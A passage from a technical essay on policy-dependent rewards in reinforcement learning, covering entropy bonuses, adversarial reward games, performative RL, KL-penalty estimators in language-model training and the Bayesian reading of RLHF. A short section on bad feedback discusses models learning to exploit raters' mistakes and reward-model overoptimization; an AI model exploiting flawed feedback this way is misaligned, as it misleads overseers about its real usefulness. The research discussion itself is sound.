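- estimates how often the current policy visits each state;
- uses the slopes at that point as an ordinary reward;
- finds a nearly optimal policy for that reward;
- adds this policy to a growing mixture, with a small weight.

To run the mixture, the agent picks one of the policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. For smooth objectives, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best value grows roughly as 1/ε, regardless of the number of states. The slope of the entropy is infinite at a state that the agent never visits, so Hazan and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm. The bound on the number of rounds then grows roughly as 1/ε² and in proportion to the number of states.

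The entropy is concave in occupancy but not in the policy's action probabilities, which is the reason for mixing whole policies rather than averaging their action probabilities. In a six-state example, two policies each spread the agent evenly over three end states. Averaging their action probabilities in each state produces a policy with an uneven spread, while picking one of the two policies at the start keeps the spread even.

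*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk and Kamoski, 2026) addresses the undiscounted, long-run version of the problem. It also derives the reward from the visitation distribution, but its algorithm finds the solution through iterative updates based on eigenvectors, without running policies to count their visits. In deterministic grid worlds, the resulting policies spread their visits about as evenly as those from methods that do count visits. This approach takes less computation, but the reward still depends on the solution, so a designer couldn't have written down its values in advance without already knowing how the best policy behaves.

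### Repeated choices without memory

A fixed reward can reproduce the surprisal bonus if the agent has no memory. For example, a robot that repeatedly faces the same choice and can't remember its earlier choices takes a given action with the same probability p every time. The reward, however, may depend on the whole history. For each action the robot takes, let N be the number of times it does something else before taking that action again. The reward is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, or zero if N is zero.

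The chance that at least k other choices come first is (1−p)ᵏ, so the average payment is

(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …

This is the series for −ln p. Anyone with a list of the robot's actions can calculate the payments without knowing its policy, so the reward is fixed. If we ignore discounting, this reward equals the surprisal bonus on average for every policy without memory, so it ranks those policies in the same order. This is consistent with Subramani and colleagues' counterexample, which allows only one choice.

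The fixed reward and the surprisal bonus are no longer equivalent once the robot can remember its past actions. A robot that strictly alternates between searching and waiting takes exactly one other action before each repeat, so the fixed reward gives it 1 for every action, although its surprisal bonus would be zero. A robot that chooses by tossing a fair coin earns less from the fixed reward, 0.693 per action on average.

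### Distributions as actions

A more general construction changes what counts as an action. Instead of searching or waiting, the agent hands over a probability distribution u, and the environment draws the action from it. The reward for choosing u in state s is

R̃(s,u) = Σ u(a) R(s,a) + α H(u).

This is a function of the state and the new kind of action, so it is a fixed reward. The robot earns 1.313 by choosing (0.731, 0.269) and less by choosing anything else. Return is linear in how often the agent chooses each distribution, and a deterministic policy is optimal. The soft Bellman equation is then an ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum taken over distributions. Todorov's controllers already work this way, since they choose distributions over next states.

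Redefining the actions provides the strongest case against a sharp distinction between the two kinds of reward, because it preserves the best behaviour, the ranking of the original policies and the size of every return. If a designer is free to define the actions, whether the surprisal bonus counts as policy-dependent depends partly on how the problem is described, just as it depended earlier on what the record of a run includes.

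The new description has two drawbacks. The robot now has infinitely many actions instead of two, although the softmax formula still gives the best one directly. The record must also include the distribution the robot chose, because someone who sees only that the robot searched can't calculate its reward. The reward already depended on these probabilities, but now they are part of the record.

Policies that behave identically can receive different rewards. A robot that submits the distribution (0.5, 0.5) earns 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193. If it instead tosses its own fair coin and submits either "certainly search" or "certainly wait", it earns 0.5 on average, because these distributions have zero entropy. An observer who saw only the searches and waits could not tell the two policies apart. The construction also requires the environment to draw the action from the submitted distribution. If the robot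 draws its own actions and only reports a distribution, it can report a fair coin, always search, and earn 1 + 0.693 = 1.693.

Expressing state entropy as a fixed reward requires a much larger change to the problem. State entropy depends on the agent's choices in every state, so the agent's "action" would have to be its whole policy, chosen once at the start. The reward is then fixed, but the problem becomes a single decision, which the Bellman equation can't break into steps.

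Defenders of expected utility can answer Diamond in the same way, by counting "the first patient gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "the first patient gets the kidney without a toss" as different outcomes and giving the first a higher value. Independence then holds. But if any feature of a lottery can become part of its outcomes, independence no longer excludes any preference.

### Rewards set by an adversary

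Zahavy and colleagues keep the original actions and let an imaginary adversary set the rewards. Their construction uses the fact that a function that curves downwards never rises above its tangents. In each row of the table of frozen rewards, for example, every frozen total is at least as large as the total with the real bonus, and the two are equal where the reward was frozen at that row's own policy. The real total is therefore the lowest that any frozen reward gives. The agent can maximise it by playing a game in which it picks a policy and the adversary picks the frozen reward that gives this policy the lowest total.

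Once the adversary has picked a reward, the agent faces a standard problem that any standard algorithm can solve. In this sense, reward is enough, as Zahavy and colleagues put it in the title of their paper. However, a single reward is not enough, because all policies tie under the adversary's best choice, the reward frozen at 0.731, so knowing it doesn't tell the agent what to do. Zahavy and colleagues instead run the game for many rounds and average the occupancy measures of the agent's policies. They prove that if both players use suitable learning rules, this average approaches the best occupancy measure, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds.

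In one version, the adversary uses the slopes at the average of all policies so far. If the robot starts with a coin toss, the first frozen reward favours searching. One round of "always search" raises the average probability of searching to 0.75. This is above 0.731, so the next reward favours waiting, and "always wait" brings the average back to 0.5. Three rounds of searching then raise it to 0.625, 0.7 and 0.75. Every policy after the coin toss is deterministic, and only the average settles at 0.731.

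The game therefore preserves the best value and the best occupancy, but the designer no longer has one reward function for the whole of training. Two robots with the same occupancy can also earn different surprisal bonuses. In the simplified world, a robot that picks "always search" at the start with probability 0.6, and otherwise always waits, has the same occupancy as the coin-tossing robot. But once it has picked, each of its actions is certain and earns no surprisal. To earn the bonus, it must convert the average occupancy back into a single policy.

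Brekelmans and colleagues use a related game to explain why penalised policies cope well with changes in reward. Their adversary may subtract an amount Δr(s,a) from each reward, as long as

Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Δr(s,a)/α) ≤ 1

in every state, where π₀ is the reference policy. The adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others. They prove that a policy's worst possible return in this game equals its return with a KL penalty for departing from π₀, and that the worst reductions are α ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)).

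For the robot with a fair coin as reference and α = 1, the adversary responds to the best policy by lowering the reward for searching by 0.380 and raising the reward for waiting by 0.620. Both actions then earn 0.620, which is the value of this decision under the KL penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water, until the agent was indifferent.

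With the plain entropy bonus, the reference policy drops out of the constraint, which becomes Σ exp(Δr(s,a)/α) ≤ 1. No single term can exceed 1, so the adversary can only raise rewards, and a guarantee against higher rewards is of little use. The adversary also can't choose the designer's original reward. The robot's best policy is 0.731 in both cases, but Brekelmans and colleagues argue that the KL version is the right one for judging robustness, and that earlier work reached odd conclusions by using plain entropy.

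The adversary's reward has the same form as a fixed reward, a number for each state and action, but the adversary chooses it in reply to the policy. If the robot always searches, the adversary can reduce its return to 0.307. Choosing by coin toss guarantees 0.5, and searching with probability 0.731 guarantees 0.620. If the adversary had to commit to its best reward first, the robot would still earn 0.620, whether it always searched, always waited or mixed the two in any proportion. Randomising in the right proportion therefore helps the robot only when the reward can respond to its policy.

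## Training on a reward that changes with the policy

Each frozen reward in the last section changed the robot's policy in the right direction, but training on it to the end overshot the best policy. Most algorithms instead calculate the rewards under the current policy, adjust the policy slightly as if those rewards were fixed, and repeat. This leads to the best policy with the surprisal bonus, but it can lead to a different one with other policy-dependent rewards, because treating the reward as fixed leaves out part of the gradient.

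### Two terms in the gradient

The gradient of expected reward is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises expected reward fastest. Suppose the agent makes a single choice with outcome x, and both the probability π(x) and the reward R(x) depend on the parameters. By the product rule,

∇ Σ π(x) R(x) = Σ R(x) ∇π(x) + Σ π(x) ∇R(x).

Since ∇π(x) = π(x) ∇ln π(x), both sums are averages over the outcomes that the policy produces:

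∇E[R(x)] = E[ R(x) ∇ln π(x) ] + E[ ∇R(x) ].

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) uses this split to compare training methods. The policy-gradient term, E[R ∇ln π], comes from changes in how often each outcome occurs, and the reward-gradient term, E[∇R], comes from changes in the rewards. When the reward is fixed, the reward-gradient term is zero, so standard algorithms estimate only the policy-gradient term, by sampling outcomes and averaging R ∇ln π over them.

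For the surprisal bonus, the reward-gradient term is zero even though the reward depends on the policy:

E[ ∇(−ln π(x)) ] = −Σ π(x) ∇π(x)/π(x) = −Σ ∇π(x) = −∇ Σ π(x) = −∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because probabilities add up to 1. For the robot that searches with probability p = 0.9, a small increase in p lowers the surprisal of searching at a rate of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and raises the surprisal of waiting at a rate of 1/0.1, or 10. The robot searches nine times as often as it waits, so the two effects cancel on average.

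An algorithm can therefore treat the bonus as fixed at each step and still follow the true gradient. With a task reward of 1 for searching and α = 1, the rewards frozen at p = 0.9 are 1.105 for searching and 2.303 for waiting, so the frozen return has a slope of −1.20 in p. The true total has the same slope at that point, 1 − ln 9 ≈ −1.20. The same proof covers a KL penalty, because the reference policy doesn't depend on the parameters. It also holds over many steps, because the cancellation happens separately in each state, but the algorithm must credit each action with the bonuses that follow it as well as its own.

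The cancellation depends on the logarithm. With the bonus 1−p from the last section and α = 1, the policy-gradient term is 2−2p, which is positive until the robot always searches (p = 1). The reward-gradient term is 1−2p. Their sum, 3−4p, is zero at the best policy, p = 0.75. An algorithm that leaves out the reward-gradient term goes past 0.75 and ends at "always search", where the total is 1, compared with 1.125 at p = 0.75.

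### A reward with nothing to maximise

Korbak and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, distributional policy gradients, which Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019. The method trains a language model to produce outputs in chosen proportions. For example, a developer might want half of a model's texts to mention women, which no score for a single text can express. The developer gives each output x a positive weight P(x), and the target probability of x is P(x)/Z, where Z is the total weight. Training then uses the update for a reward of P(x)/π(x), where π(x) is the model's probability of producing x. This reward is high for outputs that the model produces too rarely.

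Suppose there are two outputs, A with weight 3 and B with weight 1. The expected reward is

π(A) × 3/π(A) + π(B) × 1/π(B) = 3 + 1 = 4

for every policy that gives both outputs some probability. Among these policies there is nothing to maximise. But the policy-gradient term is not zero, as the table shows. The slopes are with respect to the probability of A.

| Probability of A | Reward for A | Reward for B | Expected reward | Policy-gradient term | Reward-gradient term |
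|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 10 | 4 | −6.67 | 6.67 |

An algorithm that uses only the policy-gradient term makes A more likely when its probability is below 0.75 and less likely when it is above. It ends with A at 0.75 and the other output at 0.25, the target proportions. An algorithm that used the full gradient would never change the policy. One that used only the reward-gradient term would push the probability of A away from 0.75, towards a policy that always produces the same output.

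The objective of the updates is to reduce KL(p‖π), the divergence of the policy from the target distribution p, not to maximise expected reward. The gradient of this divergence is −1/Z times the policy-gradient term. Korbak and colleagues therefore say that we cannot interpret the method as maximising the average of P(x)/π(x).

Policy-gradient methods often subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, to make their estimates less noisy. In ordinary training, the average changes with the policy, so the algorithm has to keep re-estimating it. Here the expected reward is always Z, so samples from the whole of training can contribute to one estimate. Korbak and colleagues found that subtracting Z made training more stable with small batches and helped models meet their constraints.

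The reward formula P(x)/π(x) doesn't by itself determine what training optimises, because that also depends on which terms of the gradient the algorithm calculates.

### Optimal and stable policies

When the environment responds to the policy, an algorithm may have to leave out the reward-gradient term because nobody knows how the rewards will change. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem, with examples such as recommender systems that change their users' habits. In their model, deploying a policy π determines both the rewards and the transition probabilities. They define two kinds of solution:

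- A policy is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more in the environment that the other policy itself would bring about.
- A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that the current policy has brought about.

One example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and b gives 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a positive number below 1/4. Always taking b is stable, because both actions give 1/2 at θ = 0 and switching gains nothing. The highest average reward per step is 1/2 + ε/8, at θ = 1/4. With ε = 0.2, that is 0.525, compared with 0.5 for always taking b.

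The optimal policy, θ = 1/4, isn't stable for a learner that treats the rewards as fixed. At this policy, action a gives a reward of 0.45 and action b gives 0.55, so the learner will take b more often, and the reward for b will fall towards 0.5. The policy-gradient term is −0.1 and the reward-gradient term is +0.1. They cancel, but the learner's update uses only the policy-gradient term.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure, since taking both boxes is stable but taking one box is optimal. The gradient with respect to the probability of taking one box has a policy-gradient term of −5, because taking one box pays 5 less than taking both, and a reward-gradient term of +10, because the predictor fills the box more often as that probability rises. With the surprisal bonus, by contrast, searching with probability 0.731 is both optimal and stable.

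One way to look for a stable policy is repeated retraining, which finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment change and starts again. This process may not converge. If the robot with the surprisal bonus retrained fully on each frozen reward, it would alternate between "always search" and "always wait". Mandal and colleagues add a penalty on the squared size of the occupancy measure, which discourages sudden changes. They prove that retraining then converges to a stable policy for the penalised problem if the environment responds smoothly and the penalty has a large enough weight. The weight that their proof requires grows as 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is a factor of 10,000 when γ = 0.9, so the guarantee may apply only to a problem quite different from the original.

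In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies and compares the returns after the environment has responded to each. This lets it estimate the whole gradient, including the part due to the response, without a formula for how the environment behaves. They prove that the algorithm gets close to the optimal policy in polynomial time if the objective includes an entropy bonus that is strong compared with the environment's response. The algorithm also needs to deploy experimental policies, which could be dangerous if the environment consists of other drivers.

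Stability can be impossible to achieve when the environment responds abruptly. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) considers a learner that picks a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. Earlier work had shown that, in forecasting problems where predictions affect what they predict, such mixtures can be stable however the environment responds. Mandal shows that this result does not hold in reinforcement learning when the transition probabilities also depend on the policy.

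A learner can always reach local stability, a weaker condition that weights possible improvements in each state by how often the current policy visits it, so a better action in a state that the policy never reaches doesn't count. In one of Mandal's examples, a mixture is perfectly stable locally, but for every mixture some other policy would do better by at least a fixed margin in the environments that the mixture brings about. A learner that can't find an improvement through small adjustments may therefore still be far from the best reply to its own environment.

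### Estimating a KL penalty

The two gradient terms also matter in training language models, where developers commonly penalise a model for departing from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of itself. An answer is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and there are far too many possible answers to calculate the KL divergence from the reference policy exactly, so developers estimate it from the answers the model produces.

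Let r = π_ref(y)/π(y), the probability of output y under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. Two common estimates, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

K1 = −ln r and K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

K1 and K3 are both unbiased, meaning that their average over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence. This is true of K1 by definition, and K3 only adds r − 1, whose average is zero. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples. Suppose a robot searches with probability 0.9 and waits otherwise, while its reference policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. K1 is then 0.588 for searching and −1.609 for waiting, while K3 is 0.143 for searching and 2.391 for waiting, and both average 0.368 over the robot's policy.

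A developer can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that the training software differentiates and reduces. Subtracting either estimate from the reward and treating it as a fixed number during the update gives only its policy-gradient term. Adding it to the loss gives only the reward-gradient term, because the software differentiates the formula for the estimate but not the sampling that produced the output.

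*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that differentiating an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence doesn't generally give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. This error appears in published pseudocode and open-source software, including for GRPO, a popular algorithm that puts the K3 estimator in the loss.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained language models with all four combinations. The table lists their results beside the gradients for the robot that searches with probability 0.9, where the true slope of the divergence is ln 9, or 2.20. The penalty pushes the robot back towards the fair coin when the gradient is positive and away from it when the gradient is negative.

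| Estimate and place | Slope for the robot | Unbiased gradient? | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | No | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | No | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | No | Stable |

K1 works in the reward because its reward-gradient term averages to zero, by the same proof as for the surprisal bonus. Putting K1 in the loss keeps only that term, so the penalty adds noise without holding the model near the reference policy.

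In this example, putting K3 in the reward is worse than using no penalty. The robot waits less often than the fair coin would, so the penalty should make it wait more. But K3 is large for waiting because the robot seldom waits, so subtracting it from the reward makes the robot wait even less. In Shah and colleagues' derivation, the error in this configuration is the negative gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π).

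With K3 in the loss, the slope equals that of the reversed divergence. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which Schulman added to the estimate to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but scales the penalty's strength by the same amount. Two developers could therefore measure the same divergence on average while one applied a penalty twice as strong as the other's.

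### Experiments with language models

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and each update used answers from the current model. They tried penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every weight. With K1 in the loss, training was unstable at some weights, and Llama was stable at only one of the four. When it was stable, training performed about as well as it did without a penalty, as expected from a term that averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the instability.

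The stability of K3 in the loss was unexpected, since its gradient is also biased. The paper attributes this stability to the reversed divergence, which, like the intended one, is zero only when the two policies agree. Reducing it therefore still pulls the model towards the reference policy. A bias that changes the strength of this pull is much less dangerous than one that removes or reverses it. In the robot example, the slope of 4.44 is twice the correct size but has the right sign.

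The reversed penalty leads to a different compromise with the task reward. When the robot earns 1 for searching and the penalty weight is 1, the best probability of searching is 0.707 under the reversed penalty and 0.731 under the intended one. At a weight of 0.1, the robot waits about once in 21 decisions under the reversed penalty and once in 22,000 under the intended one. The two penalties are nearly equal when the policy is close to its reference, but they differ greatly when it is far away.

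Tang and Munos found the same pattern in language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with a penalty weight of 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at a given divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so training started far from the reference policy. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

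Of Shah and colleagues' two stable configurations, K1 in the reward also produced better models than K3 in the loss. At a weight of 0.05, Qwen's average score was 6 per cent higher (in relative terms) on mathematics tests and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's was 16 per cent higher on mathematics and 4 per cent higher on science.

A further experiment comes closer to isolating the gradient as the cause. Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. For the robot, −2.25 and 4.44 add up to the correct 2.20 (with rounding). Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps, and it did better than with K3 in the loss alone and had the best scores on the science tests. K3 had made training collapse when it was used only in the reward, but it worked well once the missing term was added. The researchers could not explain the difference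 in test scores in more detail. Models trained with K3 in the loss had higher entropy and stayed closer to the reference policy by the reversed measure, but neither fact shows why they scored lower.

These results compare ways of applying a penalty and don't settle whether to use one. Larger penalty weights generally lowered scores, and training without a penalty gave the best results on a separate test of predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where a model learns from answers that older versions of it produced. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two configurations and with no penalty.

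In asynchronous training, all four gradients are biased because the samples come from an earlier version of the policy. To correct for this, each sample is weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights needed for each form of the KL penalty.

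### Repairs and a disagreement

Developers can repair the gradient without moving K3 out of the loss. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) multiply K3 by a ratio, the probability of the chosen token divided by a frozen copy of that probability. The ratio is always 1, so the value of the estimate doesn't change, but the software differentiates the numerator and treats the denominator as a constant, which restores the missing policy-gradient term. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) uses a similar estimator from the AI company DeepSeek, in which the denominator is the probability under the previous policy.

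Schulman's remaining estimate, K2 = ½(ln r)², is biased as a measure of divergence but gives the right gradient. Its derivative is ln(π/π_ref) ∇ln π, which is exactly what K1 contributes in the reward. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared K1, K2 and K3 in the loss for diffusion language models, which don't write their answers strictly from left to right. Only K2 trained stably. K3 in the loss can therefore be unstable, even though it was stable in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

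Zhang and Ba accept this analysis of the gradients but disagree with Shah and colleagues about which one to use. The exact gradient for a whole answer weights each token by its own divergence and that of every later token, because early tokens affect which later ones the model is likely to produce. A separate penalty on each token leaves out these later effects. Tang and Munos treat this omission as an error, and their imitation experiment went faster with the exact gradient. Zhang and Ba argue that the omission is an advantage when models write long chains of reasoning and the task reward is reliable.

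The main evidence comes from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. It averaged 10.6 per cent correct with WARP, an existing method that penalises whole answers, and 31.2 per cent with GRPO, which penalises tokens. Replacing GRPO's constant reference policy with a moving average of the model's own weights, which WARP also uses, raised the score to 34.8 per cent. The comparisons are between whole methods, so other differences may account for part of the gap.

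The reversed divergence also did well in their experiments. The more precise estimates calculated the penalty exactly for the most likely tokens and used one separately drawn token to estimate the rest. With these estimates, the reversed penalty scored 42.3 per cent and the intended one 36.4 per cent. Adding a term that encouraged entropy raised the intended penalty's score to 42.5 per cent and barely changed the reversed penalty's score.

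In Shah and colleagues' experiments, models wrote mathematics answers of at most 1,024 tokens and the reference policy stayed constant, so the results don't directly contradict Zhang and Ba's. Zhang and Ba's results do show that following the exact gradient of an objective may not produce the most capable model, because the objective with the KL penalty may not be quite what the developer wants. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, many current recipes for training models to reason omit the KL penalty.

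## Whether language-model training with a KL penalty is reward maximisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model gives each text x a score r(x). With a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀, the total for that text is

r(x) − β ln( π(x)/π₀(x) ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average over the model's texts is the expected score minus β KL(π‖π₀). Researchers disagree about whether training on this total is reward maximisation or a way of matching a chosen distribution of texts.

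### The two halves of the penalty

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the total is also

r(x) + β ln π₀(x) − β ln π(x).

The first two terms are a fixed reward, and the third is the surprisal bonus with temperature β. As before, the best policy is a softmax weighted by π₀:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model can write only two texts, A and B. The reference policy writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, A scores 0, B scores 1, and β = 0.5. The weight is 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × e² = 0.739 for B, so the best policy writes A with probability 0.549 and B with probability 0.451. Leaving out either half of the penalty would give a different best policy.

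| Reward for text x | Best probability of B |
|---|---|
| r(x) | 1 |
| r(x) + β ln π₀(x) | 0 |
| r(x) − β ln π(x) | 0.881 |
| r(x) + β ln π₀(x) − β ln π(x) | 0.451 |

In the second row, the fixed reward is −0.05 for A and −0.15 for B, so the best policy always writes A. Variety therefore comes from the surprisal bonus, not from a fixed penalty on text that is unlikely under the reference policy.

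The best policy gives a nonzero probability to every text that the reference policy might write, but that probability can be tiny. At β = 0.01, the best policy writes A with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the nonzero probabilities that the model can't collapse onto a few outputs, but probabilities this small don't prevent collapse in practice.

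### Distribution collapse

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the texts that tie for the highest score. They call this distribution collapse, and cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation where maximising reward made outputs less fluent and less varied.

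Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse is a separate problem from poor exploration or a badly chosen reward. Even if training sampled every possible text and the scores matched human preferences perfectly, the best policy would still produce the same text every time. In their view, a language model is a generative model, meant to produce a range of texts in the right proportions, and it is a mistake to treat it as a policy, which is meant to choose the best action.

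Khalifa and colleagues (2021) trained a model with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Infinitely many sentences contain the word, and repeating it earned no extra reward, but the trained model still had very low entropy and mentioned Paris as often as possible.

Varied sentences about Paris would have earned just as much reward in this example, so the reward alone doesn't explain the repetition. One possible reason is that the model picks its words at random, so it is more likely to include "Paris" if it has many chances to write it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that training on expected return tends to collapse onto a few outcomes even when others are about as good, and that poor exploration is only part of the explanation.

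### The Bayesian reading

The penalised total depends on π(x), so it isn't a reward function in the standard sense. We can still describe training as maximising its average, but Korbak and colleagues call this a redescription that doesn't explain why one would choose such an unusual reward. They justify the choice with Bayes' rule, taking π₀ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

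Filtering the reference model's texts also produces the best policy's distribution, without any training. Subtract 1 from both scores in the example, so that A scores −1 and B scores 0, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The evidence terms are now e⁻² = 0.135 for A and 1 for B, and we can treat them as chances of acceptance. If the reference model writes 1,000 texts, about 900 are A and 100 are B. If we accept 13.5 per cent of the As and all the Bs, we keep about 122 As and 100 Bs. The accepted texts are then 54.9 per cent A and 45.1 per cent B, as under the best policy.

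Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of the general relation. If J(π) is the expected score minus the penalty, then

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Since β ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, raising J is equivalent to bringing π closer to π*. In the example, β ln Z is 0.247 and the reference policy's divergence from π* is 0.294, so the reference policy's J is 0.247 − 0.5 × 0.294 = 0.1, which is also its expected score.

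Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of this view is that developers first choose a target distribution and then separately choose a method for approximating it. If they want a chatbot that never swears, the target can assign zero probability to every text containing a swear word and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. A bad result could mean that they chose the wrong target or that training failed to reach it.

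Their final argument is that maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse, while some methods that match a distribution work well without maximising a reward. One such method is the training with reward P(x)/π(x) discussed earlier. They infer that the penalty works because it turns training into distribution matching. These results are good evidence that matching a distribution is enough to preserve variety, but they don't show that it is the only way to preserve it, or that the variety in π₀ is worth preserving.

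The theory also leaves some observations unexplained. For example, Korbak and colleagues have no explanation for an earlier finding that the expected score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

The Bayesian reading also needs more care when the environment is random. Suppose a model can make a tool call that earns 2 or 0 with equal probability, or give an answer that always earns 1, and the reference policy picks each option with probability 0.5. Both options earn 1 on average, so the best policy under the KL penalty also picks each with probability 0.5. But weighting complete runs by exp(r/β) with β = 0.5 gives the tool call an average weight of 27.8 and the answer a weight of 7.4, so the tool call gets 79 per cent of the total. Conditioning on a good outcome therefore favours the gamble, because its lucky runs get so much weight. The two approaches agree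 when a model only writes a text and the score for that text doesn't depend on chance.

### Whether randomness is worth having

Critics of the Bayesian view reply that the best action is usually not random. Someone who asks for the shortest route to a station wants that route, not a sample from several good ones. On this view, a zero-entropy policy is often the right result, and collapse is a problem only if the model settles on a bad text.

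Korbak and colleagues partly accept this for translation and summarisation, where a user may want only the best output. But they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most likely text is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

The critics also say that if variety matters, developers should write it into the reward. Suppose a problem has two candidate answers, one right with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. A model that gets one attempt should always give the first answer. If it gets two attempts and earns a reward when either is right, it should try one answer and then the other, which is certain to succeed. If it can't see its earlier attempt, it does best by giving the first answer with probability 0.6 each time, and succeeds 76 per cent of the time. In both two-attempt cases, the reward is a fixed function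 of the attempts. It also encourages the variety the task needs, whereas staying close to ordinary web text might not.

This leaves the penalty as a practical device that keeps the model exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model can keep up with its new outputs. Limiting the size of each update or stopping training early might work as well. Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), found that an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but not the true reward that the score was meant to predict.

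### Protection against bad feedback

Defenders of the conditioned prior doubt that feedback will ever be good enough for the critics' approach. If raters can't reliably tell whether a complicated answer is true, a model that maximises their approval may learn to exploit their mistakes. A model that stays close to its original distribution, conditioned on approval, has fewer ways to do this. Someone who wants a model that predicts text well also wants a conditioned distribution for its own sake.

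*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes the safety reasoning behind such constraints. These constraints trade the best possible reward for behaviour closer to a familiar policy, and KL divergence heavily penalises actions that the familiar policy would almost never take. For example, if a model always takes an action to which π₀ gave a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8β.

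A large enough error in the reward can outweigh the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if extreme errors are rare enough (light-tailed), the best policies can become arbitrarily useful as the penalty is weakened. If extreme errors are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

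For example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write any of 1,000,001 sentences. A million are ordinary, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one is useless but mistakenly scores 1,000. β must be about 72 to keep the useless sentence to half of the output. The best ordinary sentence is then only 1.4 per cent more likely than the worst, so training has barely improved the ordinary output. A filter that keeps only sentences scoring above 0.99 would instead leave about 10,000 good sentences and the useless one, all equally likely. Both methods update the same prior, but the filter ignores how far a score is above 0.99. The case for staying close to a conditioned prior therefore also requires a limit on how much any single score can count.

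Both sides can accept that the formula for π* and the equivalence between maximising J and minimising KL(π‖π*) are theorems, and that training with the penalty maximises an expected reward if policy-dependent rewards are allowed. They disagree about what a language model is for. If it is a decision-maker that happened to learn from text, staying close to that text is useful only as a means, whereas if it is a model of what people write, or of the texts that meet some condition, the distribution of its outputs is part of the goal. How far developers can trust their feedback is a separate, empirical question.

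### Rewards for right and wrong answers

Training for mathematics and programming now often replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. Many answers can then earn the maximum reward, so reward maximisation alone doesn't determine how often a model should give each of them.

Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, to which the reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 for the correct outputs and zero for the rest, which is the reference policy conditioned on the output being correct. At β = 0, every distribution over the three correct outputs has the same value.

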